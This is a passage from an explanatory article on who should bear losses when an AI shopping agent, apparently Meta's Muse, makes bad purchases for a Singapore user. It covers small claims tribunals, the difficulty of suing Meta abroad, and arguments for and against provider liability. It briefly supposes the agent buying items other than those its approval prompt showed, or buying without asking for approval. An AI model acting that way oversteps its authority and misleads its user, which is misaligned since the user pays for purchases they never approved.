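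The Small Claims Tribunals hear claims over sales and services of up to S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides agree. The buyer has two years to file, and neither side can bring a lawyer to the hearing. Filing a claim of up to S$5,000 costs a consumer S$10, so even the S$120 shoes could be worth a claim against a shop in Singapore.

Meta is harder to claim against. Singapore users of some of its other products contract with its American parent company, and the same may be true of Muse. Serving a claim on a company abroad, arguing over which court should hear it and enforcing the result would cost far more than S$120. For small losses, her legal rights against Meta are useful mainly as support for a complaint.

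### Should Meta bear more of the loss?

Some lawyers think AI companies should bear more of the cost of their systems' errors. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. A human travel agent who booked the wrong dates would normally be responsible for the mistake. By the same reasoning, Meta should not avoid responsibility just because a program made the booking.

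The CMA's statement contains another reason to favour users, though it did not propose a new liability rule. It points out that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails. Meta can also fix an error for everyone at once, while each user can only watch her own purchases. Meta can spread the cost of errors across all purchases, too. If purchases averaged US$200 and Meta refunded one in every hundred in full, the refunds would cost US$2 per purchase, compared with the US$10 that a 5% commission would bring in.

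One argument against making Meta pay for every bad purchase is that users control much of the risk. They decide what to connect, how much Muse can do alone and whether to read each request before approving it. If Meta always paid, some people would approve requests without looking, and a few would blame Muse for purchases they later regretted. Meta might respond by charging more or by asking for approval so often that Muse became tiresome to use. Singapore's agencies have also told users that they remain responsible for how they use their agents.

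These objections are strongest when the user approved an accurate prompt, and weak when Muse bought something other than what the prompt showed or never asked for approval. The user could not have prevented either error by being more careful at the checkout, and Meta has the records to identify both. If the provider had to refund those purchases, and users remained responsible for purchases they approved on an accurate prompt, both would have a reason to take care. Meta could promise these refunds in its own terms without waiting for Parliament or a court.
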